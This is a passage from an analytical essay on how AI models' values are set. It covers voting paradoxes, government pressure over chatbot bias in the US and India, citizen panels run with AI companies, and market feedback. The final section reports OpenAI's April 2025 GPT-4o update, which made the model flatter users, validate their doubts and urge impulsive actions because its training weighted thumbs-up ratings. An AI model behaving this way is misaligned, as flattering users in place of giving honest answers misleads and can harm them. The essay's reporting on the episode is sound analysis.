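If the answer with the most first choices wins, the model writes the hedged essay. If the answer with the fewest first choices is eliminated and its supporters' second choices count instead, the frank essay wins by 55% to 45%. (Mishra's text appears to swap the winners.) But 55% prefer the frank essay to the hedged one, 75% prefer the hedged essay to a refusal, and 70% prefer a refusal to the frank essay. Whichever answer the company picks, a majority prefers one of the others, so whoever chooses the voting rule can decide the result. Mishra sensibly recommends that companies publish the rule they use.

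Arrow's theorem does not show that majority preferences usually cycle like this. Suppose the last bloc preferred a hedged essay to a frank one, as people who favour refusals probably would. The hedged essay would then beat the frank one by 70% to 30% and a refusal by 75% to 25%. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a stable result whenever opinions line up along a single scale like this. But the 30% who want a frank essay would still lose. Arrow's theorem concerns whether a group's preferences are coherent, and coherence does not make a majority any less able to override a minority.

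The usual training method gives each answer a numerical score, so the model's ranking can never go in a circle. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that this method implicitly works like a Borda count, in which an answer earns points for its position in each ranking. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the hedged essay gets 120, the refusal 95 and the frank essay 85. But if the company never shows graders the refusal, the frank essay beats the hedged one by 55 to 45. This reversal breaks Arrow's second condition, and it lets whoever selects the sample answers influence the outcome without changing any votes.

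Luise Ge and colleagues found in 2024 that common scoring methods can also fail more basic tests of fairness, and proposed alternatives that pass them. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued the same year that developers should use voting theory to choose among imperfect methods, which seems a better response to Arrow's theorem than giving up on collective judgement.

Mishra's second theorem comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1970 Sen proved that no rule for making a society's choices can guarantee, whatever people's preferences are, that it will both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide one private matter, such as the colour of their own walls.

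Mishra's illustration has three answers about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2) and that the matter is complicated (3). Grader A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and grader B ranks them 2, 3, 1. In Mishra's version, B decides both pairs they disagree on, so answer 2 wins and there is no contradiction. Sen's problem appears if A decides between 1 and 2 while B decides between 2 and 3. A's choice eliminates 2 and B's eliminates 3. Both graders prefer 3 to 1, so unanimity eliminates 1, and no answer is left.

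Mishra concludes that any model trained democratically on human ratings will violate some users' private preferences. This follows only if everyone must receive the same answer, and a shared answer is not a private matter in the way that the colour of a person's walls is. If users can change the settings, different users can receive different answers. The problem returns if some users want a say in what others read and those wishes count in the vote. People may well have such wishes about chatbots, but Mill thought that wishes of this kind should not count.

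### The order against "woke AI"

Elected officials can put pressure on model outputs. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an ideological dogma, and its account of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". It also describes real embarrassments, such as a model that changed the race of historical figures in images.

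The order is narrower than its tone suggests. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily see them, and companies can comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model. If an agency cancels a contract because a company won't fix a violation, the company pays for removing the model.

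Trump claimed to speak for the majority when he said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). He had won slightly under half of the popular vote the previous year, in an election that was not a vote on chatbot policy. A smaller group defined "woke". The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), an Associated Press report, reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, credited the conservative activist Chris Rufo with helping to define it. Most Americans might agree that a chatbot should be neutral and still disagree with Rufo about what neutrality excludes. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) similarly criticizes the order's definition of bias for pointing companies towards the government's position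 on contested issues.

An official can also mistake criticism of a politician for bias. Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. Such a ranking may be a poor answer, but a chatbot that left out only the sitting president would be less neutral than one that ranked them all.

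The White House budget office (OMB) followed with guidance for agencies on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, technical documentation, resources for users and a way to report biased outputs. For sensitive uses, agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation weakens the order's protection against real bias, but it also gives officials less control over political content.

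The Defense Department's version gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The General Services Administration, which manages many federal purchases, instead removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" from its contract clause after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, many of them critical. It issued the clause on 28 September 2026, and the clause took effect for new solicitations on 19 October (The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026)). The clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to keep their models accurate and objective. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their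 use at any time.

Nobody has defined that phrase. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop, in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it could become code for refusing to work with a company over content the government dislikes. The clause is still much milder than earlier drafts, partly because of lobbying by contractors, who wanted cheaper compliance, and civil-liberties groups, who wanted less political control. Their lobbying made it harder for officials to penalise disfavoured views. Although lobbying often works against the general public, it can sometimes protect a minority from people who claim to represent the public.

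### How the companies responded

The companies said little at first. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order, and Microsoft declined to comment. Elon Musk's company xAI praised Trump's wider AI plans but did not explain how the order would affect its chatbot, Grok. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not immediately respond.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reports a test of political even-handedness in which six models answered 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching one topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. It scored 94% itself, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%), while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The ranking needs some caution because Sonnet 4.5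 graded its own answers and the models did not all run with comparable instructions. Checks with other graders gave broadly similar results.

Anthropic had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, according to a correction to Roytburg (2025), *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*. The White House's order therefore cannot explain why the training began. The article places the announcement in the context of the administration's attacks on the company, and the order may have influenced when Anthropic chose to publicise the training.

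The test also protects some unpopular views better than others. It compares the two main sides of American politics, so a model could give poor help to monarchists or opponents of all meat-eating and still get a high score. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or some other measure of importance. That would make the score more representative, but it would give a company trying to raise its score even less reason to care about views that few people hold.

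### India and Gemini

In February 2024 a journalist asked Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. The chatbot replied that some experts had called his policies fascist. According to the South China Morning Post, the journalist's screenshots showed that it did not give similar answers about Donald Trump or Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. It was reasonable to complain about this, since a model should apply the same standard to all three.

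Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, accused Google of breaking the criminal code and a rule for internet companies. Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* explains that the rule bars them from publishing obscene, illegal and certain other material. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

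On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry told companies to get the government's explicit approval before deploying unreliable or under-tested models in the country. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) notes that the advisory, issued months before a general election, also warned companies against bias and threats to the electoral process. The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March because of its ambiguities, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, and dropped the approval requirement.

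A majority of Indians may have disliked Gemini's answer, since Modi was popular, but the government acted without asking them. Nover points out in *A warning from India* that Chandrasekhar belonged to Modi's party. That party had won a majority of seats in 2019 with about 37% of the vote. The minister also had an obvious interest in how chatbots described his leader before an election, so this case is at least as much about incumbents as about majorities.

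Google announced in March 2024 that it was restricting Gemini's answers to election questions in India. It had already begun similar restrictions elsewhere, so the minister's complaint was probably not the only cause. Refusing to discuss any candidate is neutral in a sense, but it hurts challengers more than a prime minister voters already know.

### What would a majority restrict?

Polls on whether people want strict AI regulation provide little evidence about whether a majority would restrict unpopular views. The 59% of Americans who favored strict regulation in the Rutgers survey could have been thinking about privacy, jobs or weapons. Surveys about online speech are more relevant. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of US adults wanted the federal government to restrict false information online even if this limited people's freedom to access information, and somewhat more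 wanted technology companies to do it. False information is often lawful, and people disagree about what is false, so these answers suggest that many people would restrict some lawful outputs. They don't show that a majority would restrict an opinion just because most people disliked it.

In a 1954 survey on political tolerance by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, fewer than four in ten Americans would have let someone give a public speech against religion. Community leaders were more tolerant than the general public. Americans have since become far more willing to let atheists speak, but in 1979 John Sullivan and colleagues argued that such trends can mislead, because people may have stopped minding atheists without becoming more tolerant of groups they dislike. When the researchers let respondents name the group they liked least, most were unwilling to give that group full political rights.

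A good survey on AI would use this method. Respondents would name the view they find most objectionable, then say whether a chatbot should help someone argue for it. They would also say whether they want to change only their own chatbot or everyone's, since only wanting to change everyone's is a reason for a law.

Elected officials in the United States and India have pressured companies over their chatbots, but officials can also be more tolerant than their voters, as the leaders in Stouffer's study were. Replacing officials with direct votes might remove the officials' self-interest but still leave unpopular views less protected.

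### Rights and supermajorities

Democracies do not have to let a majority decide everything. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from suppressing lawful opinions, and repealing it would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, Americans have set a very high K (the number of people who must agree) for decisions to suppress opinions.

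The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. That case concerned social media, and courts have not settled how far this protection extends to chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

Purchasing rules are harder to challenge, because the government can choose its own tools. According to Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*, the government has more freedom to decide what it buys, but may not use that power to punish a publisher whose AI conveys ideas it dislikes. Neil Chilson, a Republican former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order was "pretty light touch" because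 it mostly requires disclosure. Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, expected companies to censor themselves to keep receiving federal money. They could both be right, since a company may prefer one cautious model for all its customers to a separate one for the government. Officials can also use a contract to pressure a supplier for other reasons, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Constitutional protection is also limited because it restrains only governments. A company can still refuse to help write an essay against eating meat, and courts may even protect its right to decide what its model writes.

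Supermajority rules can help on issues the constitution doesn't address. If 60 people want to restrict an essay and 40 object, a two-thirds requirement blocks the restriction. But the effect depends on how the question is worded. If two-thirds must agree before a chatbot *may* write the essay, the same requirement blocks the essay. Some public-input exercises work somewhat similarly, because they drop statements that divide the participants. Even when the requirement applies to restrictions, it must be close to unanimity to protect a view that only 2% of people hold.

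Vote trading in legislatures gives small groups another way to win. Buchanan and Tullock argued that it lets a minority that cares intensely about one issue prevail on it by giving way on others. For example, a few legislators could support a farm bill in return for an exemption for religious chatbots. A referendum on a single question doesn't allow this kind of bargain. But the group needs some representatives, and legislators can also trade votes at the expense of groups outside the deal.

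### Does the market serve the minority?

The economist Milton Friedman thought markets avoid this problem. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he wrote that each man can choose the colour of his tie without submitting to the majority's taste. Joel Waldfogel, another economist, replied in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) that this works only when fixed costs, which stay the same however many people buy a product, are low. When they are high, companies make only what enough people want. His research on American radio found that Black and white listeners tended to prefer different stations, and that Black listeners had more stations aimed at them in cities with larger Black populations. Someone with unusual tastes therefore depends on how many neighbours share them, much as a voter does.

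Suppose 60 users want version A of a chatbot and 40 want version B. If a majority vote picks one version for everyone, the 40 don't get B. In a market where each user will pay $20, A can bring in $1,200 and B can bring in $800. If each version costs $1,000 to make, companies will make only A, so the 40 still don't get B. If B costs $500, a company can make it at a $300 profit.

The market has a clear advantage over voting when there are many users. With ten times as many users, the supporters of B could offer $8,000, far more than the $1,000 needed, but they would still lose the vote by 60% to 40%. A large market can therefore serve even a tiny minority if the minority has enough members in total and they have enough money. If each of the original 40 supporters could pay only $10, they would raise $400 and go without B even at the lower cost.

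Existing sellers may have less reason than newcomers to offer B. If the 40 would reluctantly pay $15 each for A, a company that already sells it to them would gain only $5 a head, or $200 in total, by adding B, so it would not spend $500 to do so. A newcomer could earn the full $800, at least until the existing company cut its price. Regulation that keeps new companies out of the market may therefore hurt minority users.

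The fixed cost depends on how the company produces B. Changing the model's instructions costs little because every version runs on the same trained model. The company writes a few paragraphs, tests them and adds them to the start of each conversation. Anthropic found that such instructions can substantially change Claude's political answers, and businesses that build on Claude can already write their own.

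A separately trained model needs its own data, graders, computing time and safety tests, and the company has to repeat much of this work whenever it releases a new generation. It must also pay for the chips that run the extra model, even when few people are using them. At $240 a year per subscriber, and ignoring running costs, the company needs about 417,000 subscribers to recover the cost of a $100 million model in a year, but only 42 to recover the $10,000 cost of writing and testing an instruction. Adapting an existing open model costs something in between.

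Most people who want frank essays about building heights or meat can get them by giving the model a simple instruction, because models can already write them. Such instructions do little for a group whose requests every major developer has trained its models to refuse. Similarly, if a majority uses the law to fix only the default behaviour, users who dislike it can change a setting in a minute. If the law also bans the alternative setting, even 417,000 willing subscribers can't lawfully buy what they want.

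## Can small citizen panels avoid the failures of mass politics?

A company or government that wants the public's view on AI values can convene a citizen panel instead of holding a mass vote. A citizen panel is a small group of people, usually chosen to be representative, who learn about an issue and then give a judgement on it. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *When the People Speak* (2009) that such panels can overcome rational ignorance. He accepted Downs's explanation of why voters learn so little, but argued that a panel member has a reason to form a good opinion because she can expect it to matter when she is one of a few hundred people on the panel and one of a dozen or so in her discussion group.

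In Fishkin's method, Deliberative Polling, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire and reads briefing material that experts on opposing sides have checked. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the questionnaire again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026).

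### One voice among a few hundred

If 301 panel members vote on a rule and each is equally likely to vote either way, a member has about a 1 in 22 chance of casting the deciding vote. The average American voter's chance in the 2008 presidential election was about 1 in 60 million. If each panel member is instead 60% likely to vote for one particular side, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, which is still far higher than the American voter's.

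Even so, a selfish member has little reason to study. If the better rule is worth $10 to her, a 1 in 22 chance of securing it is worth about 45 cents, far less than an hour of her time. Panels help mainly because the organisers pay members to attend and give them the material to read. A member who cares about other people has a much stronger reason to study, if somebody acts on the panel's decision. If a company follows the panel's advice only one time in ten, her effort is worth a tenth of what it would be if the company always followed it.

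Participants seem to learn. In a 2002 article, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell found that participants in a 1994 British poll on crime answered factual questions better after a weekend of discussion. But only about a third of the people interviewed for the poll attended that weekend. Those who accept the invitation may be unusually interested in politics, and matching them to the population by age and income does not correct for that.

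### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 US adults to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizers recruited participants to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore left out some of the least informed people, whom a mass vote would have included.

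Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's principles. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too unclear to understand.

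This filtering required judgement. For example, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. Many current models can send emails, so the same statement would now raise a question about values.

To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that agreed. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at a score of about 0.72.

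A statement needed support from both groups to pass, even though group A was nearly twice as large as group B. If 95% of A and 70% of B agreed with a statement, about 86% of participants supported it, but it scored 0.67 and failed. If 86% of each group agreed, overall support was the same, but the statement scored 0.74 and passed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. That is true in that popular principles govern everyone, but the scoring rule was considerably stricter than a simple majority.

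The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept the rest of the training the same. The two models performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories, including disability, of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model declined more often to give opinions on political questions.

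These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how faithfully the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so the public had no say in the trade-offs.

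The model was a research project. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released. Anthropic was free to ignore the rest because it had not promised to adopt any of it.

### Meta's forums

Participants in Anthropic's experiment voted on statements without discussing them. Meta runs its community forums with Fishkin's lab at Stanford, and they come closer to his method. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), polling firms recruit and pay participants, who talk online in groups of about 5 to 12 with an automated moderator.

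The October 2023 forum involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Majorities accepted humanlike chatbots and chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know.

Participants also became slightly more favourable towards AI. Among the 393 Americans, the share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, an NBC News report. This is a net change of about 18 people. The shift could reflect better information or briefing material that made AI look good, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

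A second AI forum followed in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. *Community Forums*, from Meta's transparency pages, lists "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?" as one of the forum's guiding questions. A participant who thought agents should not do this at all would have had to challenge the question before answering it.

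Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the 2023 forum as complementing the advice the company gets from experts and others. Ovadya and colleagues likewise conclude that the forums only inform Meta's decisions. Stanford's lab has since worked on an industry-wide forum on AI agents and a national deliberation on AI policies, both listed in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026).

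### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's work on public input began with grants of $100,000 each to ten teams, which developed tools such as video discussions and public audits of AI models (The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*). In 2025 it tried a more direct method, a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States (OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, 2025). All participants could read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained the choices.

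OpenAI then gave an AI model the Model Spec and had it rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the spec than it may appear. The participants never read the spec, and the model that ranked the answers had learned from earlier data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with them whatever the spec said. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the spec. OpenAI also chose the requests, but it deliberately picked subjective ones, which probably produced more disagreement than a random selection would have.

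Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, but it did not adopt participants' preferences for political content tailored to particular audiences and for erotica (LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025)). OpenAI had reasons to hesitate, since a permissive rule could enable large-scale political manipulation, and participants who ranked single answers had not considered such effects. A panel with more time and a briefing might have done so.

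OpenAI continued this work in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). *CoVal* published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests, all rated or written by the original participants. In a new test, people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore predict individual preferences only modestly, but they let outsiders see why participants preferred one answer to another.

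### Does consensus leave out dissenters?

The scoring rule in Anthropic's experiment protects a minority that makes up much of an opinion group, but does little for one that is small or spread across both groups. If 90% of each group agrees that chatbots should refuse to write essays against eating meat, that statement scores 0.81 and passes, even if the other 10% object strongly.

When a statement fails, the constitution doesn't cover the issue, and other principles or the company's own choices determine how the model behaves. The company may therefore still impose a restriction that a minority has blocked. Dropping divisive statements also tends to leave the company to decide the issues on which people disagree most.

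Hitzig and colleagues give an example of how a summary loses disagreement. For each request, they published a full list of criteria and a shorter "core" list of up to four popular, compatible criteria. For a question about universal basic income, the full list includes criteria asking the model to take a clear side and others asking for arguments on both sides. The core list keeps only the second kind. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core lists often reflect the dominant views among participants, and published the full lists so that others can try different ways of combining them.

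Discussion can help with this problem if dissenters are present. But if 2% of the public holds a view, about 82% of randomly chosen groups of ten will include nobody who holds it. Most participants will then hear the view only if the briefing material or an expert presents it.

An AI mediator might also help. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group in the UK wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the statement that ranked highest. Members then criticised that statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

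More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The researchers also compared the wording of the statements with each member's opinion and criticisms, and found that the revised statements gave dissenters' criticisms more than proportional weight while still respecting the majority's position. The main results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

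This is encouraging evidence that a search for agreement need not erase minority views. However, the participants discussed public policy, not AI values, and their statements did not bind anyone. A group statement can describe an objection fairly and still recommend the rule the dissenters oppose. The mediating model also has its own values, so Google would have a conflict of interest if its model summarised a panel's views on Google's chatbots.

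*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) raises a related concern about Democratic Fine-Tuning, a project in which a chatbot interviewed people and reduced each conversation to a few values, inevitably losing much of what they said. Asking participants to approve the summaries would catch some mistakes. OpenAI didn't take this step with its final proposals for the Model Spec, and lists the omission among its survey's limitations.

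### Who sets the agenda?

Whoever chooses a panel's questions can influence its conclusions without changing any member's mind. Suppose the public agrees with a company on 70 of 100 disputed rules. If the company submits 20 rules and picks 18 of them from those 70, it can truthfully announce 90% agreement. The company may do this without intending to mislead anyone, because it may prefer to ask about rules it would find easy to change.

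One safeguard is to let the public help choose the questions. A transcript published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government digital participation group, describes an exercise run with OpenAI in which 1,000 Americans answered a survey and collectively set the agenda for an online discussion. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could also add their own statements. Both methods give the public more influence than a fixed questionnaire would, though organisers still choose the general subject and decide which contributions are relevant.

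Independent organisers are another safeguard. Stanford's lab has an academic reputation to protect and publishes its results, and Anthropic's experiment had some outside involvement from the Collective Intelligence Project. But an organiser who hopes to run the next forum has some reason not to embarrass the company that would commission it. The same problem arises when companies hire private regulators. This incentive would be weaker if several companies paid into a fund and an independent board chose the organiser.

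*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the weight given to each group's preferences should itself be decided democratically, and suggests a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would have to choose those experts, and if another council did so, someone would have to choose that council's experts too. In practice, an elected legislature, a court or the AI company eventually has to decide.

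### Advice or power?

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework measures how much power an organisation has transferred to a public process. Its six levels are modelled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice when the organisation asks, on a question it has chosen |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision that takes effect unless the organisation rejects it under rules set in advance |
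| L3 | Makes a binding decision, as long as it is feasible |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition occurs, such as the release of a new model |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums at L1. OpenAI's survey also fits L1. Anthropic could have reached L2 if it had set out in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. Meta's Oversight Board comes closest to a higher level at an AI company. Its rulings on individual social media posts are binding and count as L4, but its members are not a representative sample of the public, and its advice on wider policy is only L1.

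A company can benefit from a panel even at L1. OpenAI says that a key goal of its work is to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models. Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes cost much less than reacting to regulation, being broken up under antitrust law or losing public trust. That may be good advice, but it gives a company a reason to hold a forum even if it doesn't intend to change its model. Legislators might then delay a law because the public appears to have been consulted already. Drawing on the 2023 forum, MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggests that advertisers and AI companies could benefit from teaching consumers about the technology.

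These benefits do not prove that the companies are insincere. OpenAI published its data and admitted that it had not followed some of the participants' preferences, which is more than publicity alone would require. A company could test its sincerity better by announcing in advance which decisions it will let a panel change, then reporting every recommendation along with its response. If it accepted only the recommendations that did not conflict with its interests, critics would have good evidence that the panel had no real influence.

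### Would lobbyists follow the power?

Lobbyists have little to gain from influencing current panels because companies can ignore the panels' decisions. That would change at L3. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to AI companies, and a panel of 500 is set to reject it by 260 votes to 240. Changing 11 votes would pass the rule, so each of those votes could be worth up to about $90 million to the companies.

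Randomly selected panel members are harder to influence than legislators. Nobody knows who they will be until shortly before they meet, and they have no campaigns to fund or seats to keep. Organisers can also keep members' names secret and punish anyone who contacts them, as courts do with juries. Members might still hope for a job in the AI industry, but a company would struggle to offer jobs to several hundred strangers without anyone reporting it.

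Lobbyists would probably concentrate on the people who stay from one panel to the next, such as organisers, briefing writers and expert witnesses. AI companies would have an advantage here because they know the most about their models. Panels can partly offset this by letting critics choose some of the witnesses and see the companies' evidence before the panel meets.

If a government must approve a panel's proposals, lobbyists can also wait until the panel has finished and then lobby the government. In 2019 France convened 150 citizens, chosen by lot, and gave them time to learn about climate policy and propose measures. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". Industry groups then lobbied against several of them, and the climate law of 2021 was weaker than many members had wanted.

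Some researchers hope to use AI to involve more people than a panel can hold. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents are given people's views and deliberate on their behalf. This would save users even more time than a briefing does. But it could bring back rational ignorance, because a person whose agent is one of a million has little reason to check what it says. A company that supplied many of the agents could also influence the result without lobbying anyone.

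Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a badly designed process more power can be dangerous, because it may bind an organisation to a poor decision. They agree with libertarians that individuals should ideally make most choices about AI for themselves. Like Buchanan and Tullock, they think the case for collective decisions is strongest when a choice substantially affects other people who can't easily avoid the effects. Decisions about which safety tests a model must pass before release meet this standard. But such tests can delay a valuable product by months, so a panel with real power over them would attract some of the heaviest lobbying.

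## How do real markets set an AI's values?

A company can learn how people react to its model from its customers, without convening a panel. They rate answers, keep using the product or stop, and renew or cancel their subscriptions, and the company can change the model within days. This kind of market has advantages over politics. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can try another without first persuading a majority of citizens, and people with opposite tastes can both get what they want. Companies can also try different answers to a disputed question at the same time, whereas a legislature usually has to pick one.

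The value of these advantages depends on whether a company can tell from customers' reactions what they want, and on how hard it is for them to leave.

### From a click to a model's behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how customers influence the company's models. After training a model on examples of good answers, OpenAI has it answer sample requests and scores the results with several "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct, is safe, fits the Model Spec and is liked by users. Before release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use.

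Customers' reactions can affect a model during training and again when the company decides whether to release it. Subscriptions and business contracts also influence which products a company builds, because they show what customers will pay for.

Companies miss much of what users want when they rely on ratings, usage data and cancellations. A user who wants honest criticism of her business plan may still give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises it. In usage data, someone who closes the chatbot because it solved her problem can look like someone who gave up. A cancelled subscription rarely shows why the customer left.

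People also can't reward a company for a practice they don't know about. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026 and had them choose between hypothetical subscription plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored content in answers and $11.20 to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. These sums are large compared with a typical $20 subscription, though people spend more freely in hypothetical choices than in real ones. Yet roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations, and buyers, like voters, often have little reason to find out.

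### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

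Suppose the main training signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. Training therefore favours flattery once w exceeds one third, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new version felt slightly off. But users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, so the company released it. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

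The episode offers evidence for both sides of the argument. Customers' ratings helped produce behaviour that OpenAI's written values discouraged. But the fault lasted only a few days, while California needed well over a year of bills, a veto and negotiations to pass a law that mentions excessive flattery. Users were posting absurd examples online, and the threat to OpenAI's reputation probably hurried the correction. The flattery was obvious enough for users to mock, however, and a model that flattered people a little less might have stayed in use for months.

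As part of its remedy, OpenAI also promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases even when A/B tests look good, which would give customers' immediate reactions less influence.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

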